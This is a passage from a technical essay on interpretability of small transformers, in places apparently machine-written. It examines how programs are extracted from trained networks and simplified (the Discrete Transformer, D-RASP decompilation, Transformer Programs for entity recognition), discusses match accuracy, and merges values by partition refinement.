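```

Let x_t be the current number and x_(t−1) the previous one. Both heads fetch x_(t−1), so substitution gives 1.00 x_t + 1.01 x_(t−1). The published formula is x_t + x_(t−1).

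Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues round the coefficients when printing the code. A printed 1.00 could be anything from 0.995 to 1.005, and a printed 0.01 anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the full coefficient of x_(t−1), the sum of the two, lies between 1.000 and 1.020. The average training error for this task, about 0.0001, suggests that this sum is very close to 1.000, which would make the two weights about 0.995 and 0.005. If so, the second head supplies about half a percent of x_(t−1), and deleting it would make the result slightly too small.

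The simplifier can avoid this loss by merging the heads before it applies the threshold. The order matters more in a model without sub-MLPs that finds the larger of the last two numbers. Its two heads both pass the test for "windowed max", and its output is `1.07 * V1 + -0.07 * V2`. Both variables hold the maximum and the weights add up to 1.00, so the program returns the right value. If the simplifier applied a threshold first and removed the second term, every output would be 7% too large. Zhang and colleagues call their own threshold a heuristic. In their tests on three tasks, however, it shortened `sum_last2` from 34 lines to 28 and the corresponding subtraction program from 33 to 22, with almost no change in error, and left the parity program at 34.

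The first position needs a separate check because the formula x_t + x_(t−1) doesn't specify what happens there. The printed code sets `V1` and `V2` to 0, since there is no previous number. But a head in this architecture always copies from some position, and at the start of a sequence it can read only its own. Unless something precedes the first number, the network would use x_0 where the code uses 0.

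### Parity, but only for bits

The parity program returns 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Its heads again fetch the previous value, and it also uses one sub-MLP:

```
V3 = ((V1 + -0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) + -0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

Multiplying out the first line gives

V3 ≈ 3.57 x_t x_(t−1) − 1.464 x_t − 1.464 x_(t−1) − 0.010.

The output line multiplies this by −0.56, which contributes 0.82 to the coefficient of each input. The direct terms add another 0.17 to each, since `V1` and `V2` are the same number. The complete expression is

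output ≈ 0.99 x_t + 0.99 x_(t−1) − 2.00 x_t x_(t−1) + 0.006.

Zhang and colleagues publish x_t + x_(t−1) − 2x_t x_(t−1). Algebra alone doesn't get from one to the other, so the last step must round the coefficients and drop the constant. With two bits, there are only four cases to check:

| x_t | x_(t−1) | Printed code | Published formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
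| 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.014 | 0 |

The largest difference is about 0.014, which rounding in the printed coefficients can explain. If the program rounds its output to the nearest whole number, the published formula gives the same results as the code on this domain.

The formula does not compute parity for numbers other than 0 and 1. Given 3 and 1, it returns 3 + 1 − 6 = −2, although their sum is even and so has parity 0. The four cases also don't determine the formula, since the absolute difference |x_t − x_(t−1)| and x_t + x_(t−1) − 2 ReLU(x_t + x_(t−1) − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, give the same results on bits. But if both inputs are 0.5, the published formula returns 0.5, the absolute difference returns 0, and the ReLU version returns 1.

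Zhang and colleagues give ReLU as an example of the function inside a sub-MLP. A sub-MLP made of ReLU units can only join straight-line pieces, so it can't multiply two arbitrary numbers, but it can match a product for the four possible pairs of bits. A formula with a multiplication sign therefore gives the correct output for bits, but the sub-MLP may not compute that output by multiplying.

The program for bitwise AND, which returns 1 only if both bits are 1, is a clearer example. PySR's formula for its sub-MLP divides by `V1 + -0.52`. On the four pairs of bits, the whole program returns about 0.003, 0.003, 0.003 and 1.003, which round to the correct answers. If `V1` were 0.52, the formula would divide by zero, whereas the network would return a finite number. A simplifier that knew the two input bits, x_t and y_t, are always 0 or 1 could shorten the program to x_t multiplied by y_t. General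 algebra would leave the division in place because it has to allow for all real numbers.

For the larger of two numbers, the printed code expands to roughly 0.995 x_(t−1) + 0.001 x_t + 0.995 ReLU(x_t − x_(t−1)), which Zhang and colleagues publish as x_(t−1) + ReLU(x_t − x_(t−1)). The published formula equals the maximum for every pair of real numbers, not just the sampled inputs, because the ReLU term adds the difference when the current number is larger and adds nothing otherwise. This doesn't establish whether the network also returns the maximum for numbers far outside its training range.

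### A correct formula for a different calculation

In the gravity task, the inputs are a series of forces, and the model predicts an object's position from them and from earlier positions. Michaud and colleagues define the task as follows: subtract 1 from the input to get the force, add the force to the velocity, and add the velocity to the position. If u_i is the current input and y_i the new position, this gives

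y_i = 2y_(i−1) − y_(i−2) + u_i − 1.

Zhang and colleagues' extracted program has four heads with fixed offsets and several sub-MLPs. Its offsets fit a layout in which ten inputs come first, followed by the positions predicted so far. On that reading, "fixed offset 9" fetches the current input, which a reader could hardly guess from the label. Substituting everything into the output line gives approximately

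y_i = 1.50y_(i−1) − 0.50y_(i−3) + u_i + 0.50u_(i−1) − 1.53.

This formula is nearly equivalent to the definition, though it looks wrong. The same rule held one step earlier, so y_(i−1) = 2y_(i−2) − y_(i−3) + u_(i−1) − 1. Solving for y_(i−2) and substituting it into the rule for y_i gives exactly 1.5y_(i−1) − 0.5y_(i−3) + u_i + 0.5u_(i−1) − 1.5. The network never uses the position two steps back.

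Replacing the extracted rule with the textbook one would give a shorter program with a familiar formula, but it would misdescribe the network, even though the two rules might agree on all the test data. Changing y_(i−1) by 1 while keeping the other values fixed would change the network's next prediction by about 1.5, and the textbook rule's by 2. Algebra on the extracted code is safe as long as it doesn't assume that the earlier outputs obey the task's rule.

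Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar case. Their model of a spring normally learns y_i = y_(i−1) − y_(i−2) + x_i. When they prevented it from reading the last two outputs, it learned y_i = −y_(i−3) + x_i + x_(i−1), which follows from the usual rule by the same kind of substitution. They present this as a way to steer a model towards a chosen form of algorithm.

### Where the method succeeds and fails

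Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 1.00 on most of their benchmark. The exceptions are binary addition (0.99), checking whether parentheses balance (0.98), dividing a binary number by 3 (0.67), and simulating motion in a magnetic field (0.02). MIPS also failed on the last three but solved binary addition completely. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer handled tasks with continuous values, such as moving averages and a damped oscillator.

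The networks had not learned the two worst tasks, division by 3 and the magnetic field, even before extraction. Their training losses were 0.22 and 112, compared with less than a millionth for many other tasks. The networks' accuracy doesn't show whether an extracted program would reproduce their mistakes; that would require measuring match accuracy. Michaud and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only tasks that their networks solved perfectly, so a correct program necessarily agreed with the network on the test data.

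### Excess heads and longer programs

Adding the last two numbers takes one attention head. Zhang and colleagues extracted a 22-line program for this task from a network with one layer, one head and no sub-MLPs. A network with four layers, eight heads per layer and eight sub-MLPs per layer gave a 123-line program. Parity programs ranged from 25 to 102 lines, and spring programs from 28 to 124. In the larger networks, several heads often fetched the same number, each with its own lines of code and output weight.

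To reduce this redundancy, Zhang and colleagues added an l1 penalty during training, which increases the loss by 0.001 times the sum of the absolute output weights. They tested it on networks with four layers, four heads per layer and four sub-MLPs per layer:

| Task | Lines without penalty | Lines with penalty | Error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of last two | 78 | 22 | 0.0001 |
| Parity of last two | 85 | 42 | 0.0087 |
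| Spring | 96 | 34 | 0.0001 |

(Another table in the paper gives 86 lines for the first program without the penalty.)

The penalty discourages duplicate heads whose weights partly cancel. Weights of 1.07 and −0.07 are penalized as much as a single weight of 1.14, although their combined effect equals that of a weight of 1.00. But the penalty is the same for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as for 1 and 0, so it doesn't directly favor dropping one of two duplicate heads that split a weight between them. Merging identical heads after extraction removes the duplicate in both cases.

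Training with the penalty produces a different network, whereas merging simplifies the program of an existing one. A researcher who is free to choose the network may well prefer the penalized version, whose program has 22 lines instead of the original's 78. But that shorter program can't replace the original's for someone who needs to explain a network already in use.

Some spare heads match neither hypothesis. In the bitwise AND network, one head has a disordered attention pattern, but neither the later components nor the output layer use its output. The same is true of a head in the network that finds a minimum without sub-MLPs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unmatched heads in their benchmark are noise or redundancy. Since nothing uses the output of these two heads, deleting them doesn't change what the networks compute.

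If the answer depends on an unmatched head, that head needs a new hypothesis. For a task that retrieves a value by its key, Zhang and colleagues added a test for heads that select equal keys, and the extracted program had almost no error. For a task that averages all numbers so far, they let the head spread its attention and treated averaging as an extra operation. In both cases, they knew what kind of head to look for because they knew the task. When nobody knows what a head is for, the program can keep the head's learned calculation without a label, but this makes the program longer.

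## Cutting a sixteen-million-line translation to three lines

The Transformer Program and the Discrete Transformer both require a special architecture, so neither helps someone who already has an ordinary network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Xinting Huang, Aleksandra Bakalova and colleagues start from small transformers with the standard GPT-2 design, trained in the usual way. They translate a network into code, which can run to millions of lines, and then cut it to a handful of lines. The translation is exact given one assumption, but nearly all the cuts are approximate, so the final program is only as reliable as the measurements that support the cuts.

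### Translating GPT-2 into D-RASP

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), keeps select and aggregate but uses scores instead of true-or-false predicates. Each select operation has a matrix of scores, with a row for every possible query value and a column for every possible key value. Aggregate uses softmax, as ordinary attention does, to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then returns the weighted average of the values. If several select operations feed the same aggregate, it adds their scores before applying softmax. Elementwise operations stand for feed-forward layers, and project operations turn a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

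A GPT-2 network begins by adding two vectors at each position, one for the token and one for the position. D-RASP keeps these apart as the variables `token` and `pos`. This works because an attention score is the product of a query and a key, each the sum of a token part and a position part. Multiplying out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one select line with its own matrix. The matrix's rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so the program has the same number of lines whether the network's internal vectors hold 16 numbers or 256.

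Layer normalization prevents the terms from being separated in this way. Before a component reads the residual stream, the network subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which depends on all the terms together. Huang and colleagues replace each divisor with a learned constant, citing earlier evidence that fine-tuned language models can do without the division with little loss in performance. They prove that the D-RASP program then computes exactly what the modified network does, but they have to measure whether the modified network still behaves like the original.

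### Why depth multiplies the code

Each attention head produces a new version of every variable that exists when it runs. With four heads, the two starting variables become ten. Huang and colleagues also split each feed-forward layer into one function per input, which doubles the ten to twenty. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables.

The number of select lines grows even faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. Four heads, each with 2,000 possible queries and 2,000 possible keys, need 16 million select lines. These are nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines in the translation of a four-layer network with four heads per layer. A one-layer network with four heads needs only 56.

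Both totals include lines added by splitting feed-forward layers, a step that is not part of the exact translation. Without that step, the paper's formula gives 331,700 lines for the larger network and 38 for the smaller one. Nobody has to write out either version in full, because pruning starts with whole components and expands only those that remain.

### Pruning with trained gates

Nearly every line of the translation adds a little to every score, so deleting only code that can't affect the answer, as in the sorting program, would remove almost nothing. Huang and colleagues instead put a gate on each connection between components. The gate holds the probability that the connection stays, and training adjusts all the gates together. The training loss has two parts. One measures how far the pruned network's output probabilities differ from the original's. The other is the expected number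 of remaining connections times a coefficient. A larger coefficient gives a shorter program.

When a gate closes, a constant replaces the removed input. The constant is trained to keep the outputs as close to the original's as possible. Because it is the same at every position of every sequence, it carries no information about the input, but it preserves the input's typical effect. Replacing a variable's classifier weights with their midpoint instead of zero works for the same reason.

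The pruning has three rounds. The first removes connections between whole components, such as a head and a later feed-forward layer. The second expands the remaining connections into separate paths from the input and prunes those. The third prunes individual query-key pairs. If only the key of a pair matters, the program can keep a select line that favors certain keys regardless of the query.

Splitting a feed-forward layer replaces a function of several variables, f(u, v), with a sum of functions of one variable, g(u) + h(v). The pieces are easier to read, but they are newly trained small networks, not parts of the original. Such a sum can't express every function. For example, one of the transformers recognizes strings of an even number of a's, so it has to check whether the distance between the current position and the start marker is even. That depends on both positions jointly, so splitting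 failed and the layer stayed whole. In the published programs, 88% of the feed-forward operations have a single input.

Repeating the pruning with different coefficients gives a range of programs for the same network, from long and accurate to short and less accurate. *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, prints the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%, and its project page lets readers compare the results of different pruning runs. The choice of run often matters little. For 10 of 21 networks, all the runs that reached 90% gave the same program, and for another 7, the runs differed from the published version only in added or missing connections.

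### One program from two networks

The networks with 56 and 16,201,616 lines both learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. The input is a start marker, the letters and a separator, and the network has to produce the answer after the separator. Pruning cut both translations to the same program:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k),
                  special_op=(uniform selection))
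prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first operation has no selector, so it gives every token so far the same weight and returns their relative frequencies. The letters "obro" and the two markers make six tokens, so "o" has a frequency of two sixths, and "b" and "r" one sixth each. The project operation scores each letter in proportion to its frequency, so the answer is "o". The `special_op` part excludes the markers, which could otherwise tie with the letters in a very short string.

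This program agrees with the one-layer network on 99% of sampled inputs and with the four-layer network on 100%, after rounding. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks that differed only in their random seed. Pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks yielded the same program. A D-RASP program doesn't depend on which head performs an operation, which is convenient for comparing algorithms, but someone who wants to edit the network would still need to know where the counting happens.

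The program differs from the networks in its confidence. Huang and colleagues multiply the matrices in their library by 10,000 to make the softmax almost all-or-nothing. In a string of 150 letters, a letter that occurs just once more than any other then leads by about 66 in the scores, and the program gives it a probability of practically 1. The network may give the top letter a much lower probability when two letters are nearly tied. Match accuracy doesn't measure this difference, because it compares only the top answers.

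### Names that the computer can run

In the unique-copy task, the network reads a list of distinct numbers and a separator, and then repeats the list. Leaving out the special rules for markers, the extracted program amounts to this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
output = a2, or the end marker if a2 holds no number
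```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just repeated 23. The first pair of lines has stored the previous token at every position, so `a1` holds 23 at the position of the 6. The second pair finds that position and fetches the 6. At the separator, a special rule fetches the first number. After the network repeats the 9, no number gets a high score because only the separator has followed a 9, so a built-in preference for the end marker makes the network output it.

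This is an induction head, like the one in Friedman and colleagues' in-context program. Replacing the first head's branches in that program with "key equals query minus one" was an untested idea. The software here makes that replacement and measures its effect.

The expression `k==q-1` is a primitive, and it works as a name, because a reader understands it without looking at the numbers in the matrix. Unlike a variable name, it is also part of the computation, so a wrong one shows up in the outputs. If somebody changed `k==q-1` to `k==q-2`, the program would copy the wrong numbers and the match accuracy would collapse. (Free-text names can go through a similar test, but someone first has to turn the words into code.)

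The library for attention and output matrices is a small set of primitives, including "key equals query" (`k==q`), fixed offsets, every second or third position, attention to a particular marker, a preference for early or late keys, and uniform selection. For each learned matrix, the software tries these in a fixed order and accepts the first one that keeps match accuracy at 95% or more of its value after pruning. The accepted primitive may therefore not be the one closest to what the network learned. For attention matrices, the order starts with uniform selection and attention to markers, and `k==q` comes later.

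Even so, the test can be stricter than a person judging the matrix by eye. Huang and colleagues remark that several of the matrices learned by a network that copies a list backwards resemble primitives. A person would probably have named all of those matrices, but only one replacement succeeded. The researchers suspect that the network treats the markers in ways that no primitive in the library covers.

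Most operations have no such name. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations. The software retrains the remaining matrices to push their entries first towards zero and then towards whole numbers, and it stops when match accuracy falls below 91% of its value after pruning. The loss in this step measures success at the task, not agreement with the network, so where the network makes mistakes, retraining pushes the program towards the correct answers. Only the limit on match accuracy restricts how far the program can depart from the network.

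### Operations read from a dozen samples

The sorting program has five lines, two of which do most of the work:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

No primitive fits the matrix `(a)`. Its entries are largest where the key is slightly larger than the query, and they shrink as the key increases further. So if the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the program has just written 9, the head gives most weight to 10 and less to 15. When the query is the separator, the head gives most weight to the smallest number, which starts the sequence.

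The line count doesn't include the contents of this matrix, which has a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers, so it has more than 22,000 entries. A nine-line program for another copying task has a much larger matrix in one of its select lines. The program compares groups of three tokens, and with 16 possible tokens there are 4,096 such groups, so the matrix has about 16.8 million entries.

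The sorting program's third line has no primitive either. Huang and colleagues explain it with twelve sample inputs and their outputs. In these samples, the operation "hardens" its input by picking the number with the largest weight. When no larger number remains, the weights are spread out and the operation produces the end marker.

The first half of this description matches a function already in the library, `f_harden`, which returns 1 for the largest entry and 0 for the rest. The software tried this function and still found no match, so hardening alone doesn't fully explain the operation. The missing part may be the end marker, which the paper explains in two ways. According to the main text, the operation produces the end marker when no number has a decisively high weight. According to the appendix, it does so when the start marker has a high weight. Both explanations may be true of the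 samples, but they imply different outputs for an input whose weight is spread evenly over ten numbers with almost none on the start marker. Neither explanation is code, so the program's 90% match accuracy is not evidence for either.

The choice of samples can change the description. A counting network, which reads 12 and 16 and then writes 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, has a similar feed-forward operation. Samples for the outputs 1 and 10 clearly show the hardening, but those for 100 show no clear effect, which Huang and colleagues attribute to another line that favors large numbers. If they had looked only at 1 and 10, they would have had no reason to qualify the description.

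The program for brackets nested up to four deep depends on a feed-forward operation that was interpreted from eleven samples. At each step, the network has to list every symbol that may come next: an opening bracket "a", a closing bracket "b", or the end marker. The program first computes the relative frequencies of the two brackets and the start marker, and the feed-forward operation uses these to decide whether each symbol is allowed. In the samples, "a" is allowed if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than four times the number of start markers. There is only one start marker, so this means fewer than four brackets are open. The network works with averages, and the start marker's share gives it a unit for measuring the others. "b" is allowed if there are more a's than b's, and the end marker is allowed if the numbers are equal.

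This description is precise enough to run and would be easy to check completely. The operation's input depends only on how many a's and b's have occurred, and valid strings of up to 150 brackets allow fewer than 400 combinations of these counts, so a loop could compare the rule with the operation on all of them. The sorting operation can't be checked this way because it takes about 150 weights as input, which gives too many cases to list. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a new primitive to the library when manual inspection reveals what an operation does. Such rules would then be tested in the same way as the other primitives.

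The rule can't describe the original network perfectly, because the rule is the definition of the task and the network fails on 1.7% of strings with more than 100 brackets. The network breaks the rule at least once in each string it fails on.

### What 90% match accuracy allows

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy reaches 90%. Match accuracy compares the program with the original network, including its real layer normalization, so it also counts errors caused by replacing layer normalization. A match requires agreement at every scored position. For the bracket task, the program must allow the same set of next symbols as the network at every step.

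The 90% limit on match accuracy is stricter for longer outputs. When a network copies 100 numbers and writes an end marker, it makes 101 predictions, and the program must agree with all of them for the input to count as a match. If disagreements were independent, 90% match accuracy would mean agreement on about 99.9% of individual predictions. The most-frequent-letter task has one prediction per input, so a program at the limit would disagree with the network on one input in ten.

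The inputs are up to 150 tokens long and are sampled at random from the same kind of data as the training set. For most tasks, their lengths are spread evenly over the range, so inputs of up to 15 tokens make up about a tenth of the sample. A program could disagree with the network on all of these and still pass. The published figure for each program is an average over all lengths, so it doesn't show whether the mismatches are scattered or concentrated in one kind of input. It also doesn't cover inputs that the task excludes, such as lists with repeated numbers in the sorting task.

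Later steps can take a program below the limit. A program that just reaches 90% after pruning could drop to 85.5% when a primitive replaces a matrix, because the software accepts 95% of the earlier value. Here are some of the published figures:

| Task | Match accuracy after pruning | Match accuracy of final program |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter, four layers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Brackets up to four deep | 1.00 | 0.99 |
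| Unique copy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sorting | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Counting, two layers | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Three interleaved majority votes, two layers | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The last two programs have a match accuracy below 90%, although for both tasks a program from a different network exceeded that. Most of the others are well above 90%, and 14 of the 22 published programs reach at least 98%. In a blog post that shares the title of *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Bakalova writes that four of them "retain >90% of the original model's performance", but performance at a task is a different measure from match accuracy.

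When primitives replaced the matrices in the unique-copy program, the share of lists it copied correctly rose from 93% to 100%, but its agreement with the network rose only from 92% to 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile. The network copies at least 99% of lists correctly, so a program that is almost always right should agree with it on about 99% of them.

Huang and colleagues say in the paper's list of questions and answers that they chose the 90% limit "based on common sense". They add that most other settings made little difference in preliminary experiments, and that they used the same settings for every model. This is a fair defense against the charge of tuning the method to each task, but it doesn't show which tenth of the inputs a program may get wrong.

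### Length generalization as a condition

The networks were all trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens and counted a network as length-generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs longer than 100 tokens. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. If so, the networks that generalize should be the ones that contain such a program.

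The results largely fit this. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalized to longer inputs than it was trained on, and decompilation succeeded for all eight. Both generalization and decompilation failed on the other three, which were copying strings with repeated symbols, finding the parity of a string of bits, and binary addition. The remaining 17 tasks were formal languages, meaning sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks generalized on 14 of them, and decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14 and none of the other three.

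Some of the nine successes were easy. The program extracted for strings made only of 1s ignores its input, and the programs for two other languages use only the current symbol. These three programs therefore contain no attention.

The five languages where a network generalized but decompilation failed all needed the real layer normalization. One is the language of brackets up to three deep. Decompilation succeeded for depths two, four and twelve, so depth three probably has a short program too. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program because of layer normalization, but say this appears to be uncommon. For another of the five languages, theory predicts that no program of the relevant kind exists.

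Generalization isn't necessary for decompilation either. Huang and colleagues write on their project page that models that don't length-generalize "cannot be decompiled", but an experiment in their paper has exceptions. For each of the eight successful tasks, they trained ten networks with different random seeds. On the interleaved majority task, none of the ten generalized, but two were decompiled. On reverse copying, eight generalized and nine were decompiled. By contrast, when the task was to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring symbols occurs twice, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled.

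Some of the failures may be due to the length of the inputs used for pruning. These run up to 150 tokens, so a program for a network that becomes unreliable after 50 has to reproduce its erratic answers on longer inputs. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond, and repeated the first round of pruning on only the shorter inputs. Three of the six could then pass the 90% limit. For the other three, match accuracy was still near zero once the researchers replaced the layer normalization, even though these networks solve the task at those lengths. Huang and colleagues also note that a program valid only up to 50 tokens can't explain why a network fails at 60.

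Huang and colleagues don't consider the failures a defect of the method, because a network that relies on a patchwork of heuristics has no short program to find, and learning this is a result in itself. That view is reasonable when other evidence points to such heuristics, but a failed decompilation alone is weak evidence of them, as the brackets of depth three show.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* does not claim that its method works on large language models. According to the slides for the paper, such a model as a whole probably can't be reduced to a short program, which the paper attributes to the variety of the model's training data. A language model might still contain short programs for particular jobs. Induction heads, which researchers have found in real language models, do much the same thing as the unique-copy program. The paper leaves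 the search for others to future work.

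## Grouping words and category values in an entity-recognition program

News text contains thousands of different words, far more than the small artificial alphabets used in sorting, counting and copying tasks, and a program with a separate rule for each word would be unreadable. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to find names in news articles. It learned to group the words during training, and the extracted code refers only to the groups. This shortens the code, but readers still have to work out what each group stands for.

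The task is named entity recognition, and the data is CoNLL-2003, a standard set of labelled sentences from Reuters. Names come in four types: person, organization, location and miscellaneous. Each type has one label for the first word of a name and another for any words that follow, and a ninth label marks words outside names. For example, B-LOC marks the first word of a location, and B-ORG marks the first word of an organization.

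The vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common words, and one marker stands for all others. The program describes each word with four categorical variables of 32 values each. If a single variable held the word, every predicate that used it as a query would need 10,000 rows. The four variables allow 32⁴ = 1,048,576 different codes, and each value of a variable covers about 312 words on average.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
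|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

Precision is the percentage of the names a model marks that are correct, recall is the percentage of the true names that it finds, and F1 combines the two. The word-only baseline gives each word its most common label in the training data. The Transformer Program scores higher because it finds more of the names, which Friedman and colleagues take as evidence that it uses context. Grouping words could also raise the score by applying what the program learned about common place names to rare ones, so the score alone doesn't prove that the program uses context. However, the code shows it using neighboring words.

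Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) repeated the comparison in *Adaptive Transformer Programs* and found a similar gap, with an F1 of 75.8 for the Transformer Program and 66.6 for the standard transformer. But these standard transformers are weak compared with the ordinary transformer encoder in *TENER* (2019), which reached 89.57 on CoNLL-2003. The setups differ, because Friedman and colleagues dropped long sentences and rare words, but these scores give no reason to think the extracted program is close to the best available models.

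### How training forms the groups

Training chooses a word's four values in much the same way as it chooses gates and predicates. It starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. Words with similar uses therefore start close together, and training moves them when doing so improves the predicted labels. Training does not favor groups whose members a person could describe in a phrase.

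The converter prints each variable as a Python Enum, a list of named constants. Friedman and colleagues show the most common words for eleven values of the variable `Var3`, including these four:

```
V03 = ['at', 'AT', 'In', 'Saturday', 'match', 'At', ...]
V05 = ['during', 'leader', 'quoted', 'manager', 'came', ...]
V06 = ['Akram', 'TORONTO', 'BALTIMORE', 'BOSTON', ...]
V09 = ['Australia', 'France', 'Spain', 'England', ...]
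```

V09 looks like a list of countries, but "Netherlands" and "Finland" are in V10, together with "countries" and "Kurdish". V06 contains three city names in capital letters and the surname Akram. V05 has no obvious theme. Words that share a value of `Var3` can still differ in the other three variables, so a word's group in one variable is only part of the information the program has about it.

### From a location label to the word before it

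A city name in a sports report can refer to the place or to its team, so the program often has to choose between B-LOC and B-ORG. To see how it chooses, Friedman and colleagues looked for the classifier weights that differ most between these two labels. Many of these weights belong to the variables of the word itself, and others to its position or to the outputs of attention heads. One head output, `attn_0_3`, favors B-LOC when its value is V03.

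That value comes from the head `attn_0_3`. In its code, each position from 2 onward reads the one before it, and the head copies `Var3`. In "at BOSTON", "at" has the value V03, so the head writes V03 into the record for "BOSTON". The classifier then raises the score of B-LOC relative to B-ORG. In Friedman and colleagues' summary, B-LOC becomes more likely after a preposition like "at" or "In".

This summary makes two generalizations. The first is that the head copies the previous token at every position. The paper prints the head's branches only for positions 2 to 6, and the first head of the in-context program, which also seemed to copy the previous token, had an exception at its last position. A reader can check this in full, because the predicate for `attn_0_3` has only 32 rows. The second is the word "preposition", which is harder to check because it replaces a list of a few hundred words,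 some of which, such as "Saturday" and "match", are not prepositions. After either of these words, `attn_0_3` gives "BOSTON" the same V03 as it does after "at".

### Merging values exactly

If two words have the same values for all four variables, the program processes them identically. In another program by Friedman and colleagues, which sorts questions by topic, "when" and "date" both have the values 7, 6, 14, 6. Swapping one for the other would never change an output, so a simplifier can treat them as one word.

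A simplifier can also merge two values of a variable if every later component treats them alike. What this requires depends on how the component uses the variable:

- If a head uses it as a query, both values must select the same key.
- If a head uses it as a key, no query may select either value, because a query that selects one never selects the other.
- If a head copies it, everything that reads the copy must treat the two values alike.
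- If a lookup table reads it, both values must give the same result for every value of the other input, or results that later components treat alike.
- If the classifier reads it, both values must have the same effect on which label wins.

The conditions on copies and tables refer to other groups, which the simplifier may not have worked out yet. It therefore uses partition refinement, which starts with all values of each variable in one group and splits a group whenever some component treats its members differently. Each split may reveal further differences, so the simplifier repeats the process until a full round produces no splits.

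In an invented example, a variable has six values, numbered 0 to 5. Head H uses the variable as a query to select a position, and table T maps it to a code of 2, 5 or 7. Head K uses only the code as its query, selecting position 2 for code 2 and position 3 for codes 5 and 7. For now, the classifier reads only what the two heads copy.

| Value | Position H selects | Code from T | Group after round 1 | Group after round 2 |
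|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | A | A |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | A | A |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | B | B |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A | C |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | B | B |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | A | C |

In round 1, head H separates values 2 and 4 from the others, and head K separates code 2 from codes 5 and 7. Table T causes no split yet, because all three codes started the round in the same group. In round 2, code 2 has its own group, so table T separates values 3 and 5 from 0 and 1. Round 3 changes nothing. The six values now form three groups, and the three codes form two.

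A simplifier that only looked for identical rows would merge just 3 and 5. It would keep 0 and 1 apart because T gives them different codes, even though no later component distinguishes those codes.

The same method minimizes finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time, moves to its next state after each, and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. Minimization starts with a group of accepting states and a group of rejecting states. It splits a group if the same symbol takes two members to different groups. Once unreachable states are removed, this gives the smallest deterministic automaton that accepts the same strings.

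Applied to an extracted program, the method is exact but may miss some merges. For example, it would keep two values apart if they select different positions, even if those positions always hold the same word. The merges it does make don't need to be checked on test sentences, because each variable in the simplified program always holds the group of the corresponding original value, so the two programs must give the same answers. Testing every sentence would be impossible here, since 10,000 words allow 10¹²⁰ sequences of 30 words.

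### Why classifier weights almost never match

Predicates often have identical rows because each row has so few options. If 32 rows each selected one of 32 keys at random, they would use only about 20 different keys. Trained predicates can be more repetitive. One head in the question-sorting program has sixteen query values but selects only four positions, so the converter prints four branches, the largest of which covers seven values.

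Each of these matches applies only within one predicate. If keys were chosen at random, two given values would select the same key in one predicate with probability 1 in 32, and in two predicates with probability 1 in 1,024. The converter therefore merges branches separately in each predicate and keeps the original values everywhere else.

This kind of merging shortens the program by some measures. Lai-Dang and colleagues measure program length by counting active components, including the branches of predicates. By this count, the question-sorting program has 5,520 lines and their version has 827. They got the shorter program by changing the architecture and training a new network, so it isn't a simplification of the longer one.

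Two values are much less likely to match in the classifier. The entity-recognition program has 23 categorical variables: four for the word, one for its position, sixteen from attention heads and two from lookup tables. Each variable has 32 values, and each value has a row of nine weights, one per label, for a total of about 6,600 weights. Nothing in training pushes two rows to become exactly equal.

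If the classifier also reads the variable in the invented example, partition refinement will probably leave all six values separate. A simplifier can still use groups A, B and C in the code for the heads and the table, and keep the original values for the classifier. This keeps the program exact, but readers have to follow two versions of the variable. It also doesn't work for every variable. In the entity-recognition program, `attn_0_3` copies `Var3` and the classifier reads the copy, so the head has to copy the original values.

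### Merging values approximately

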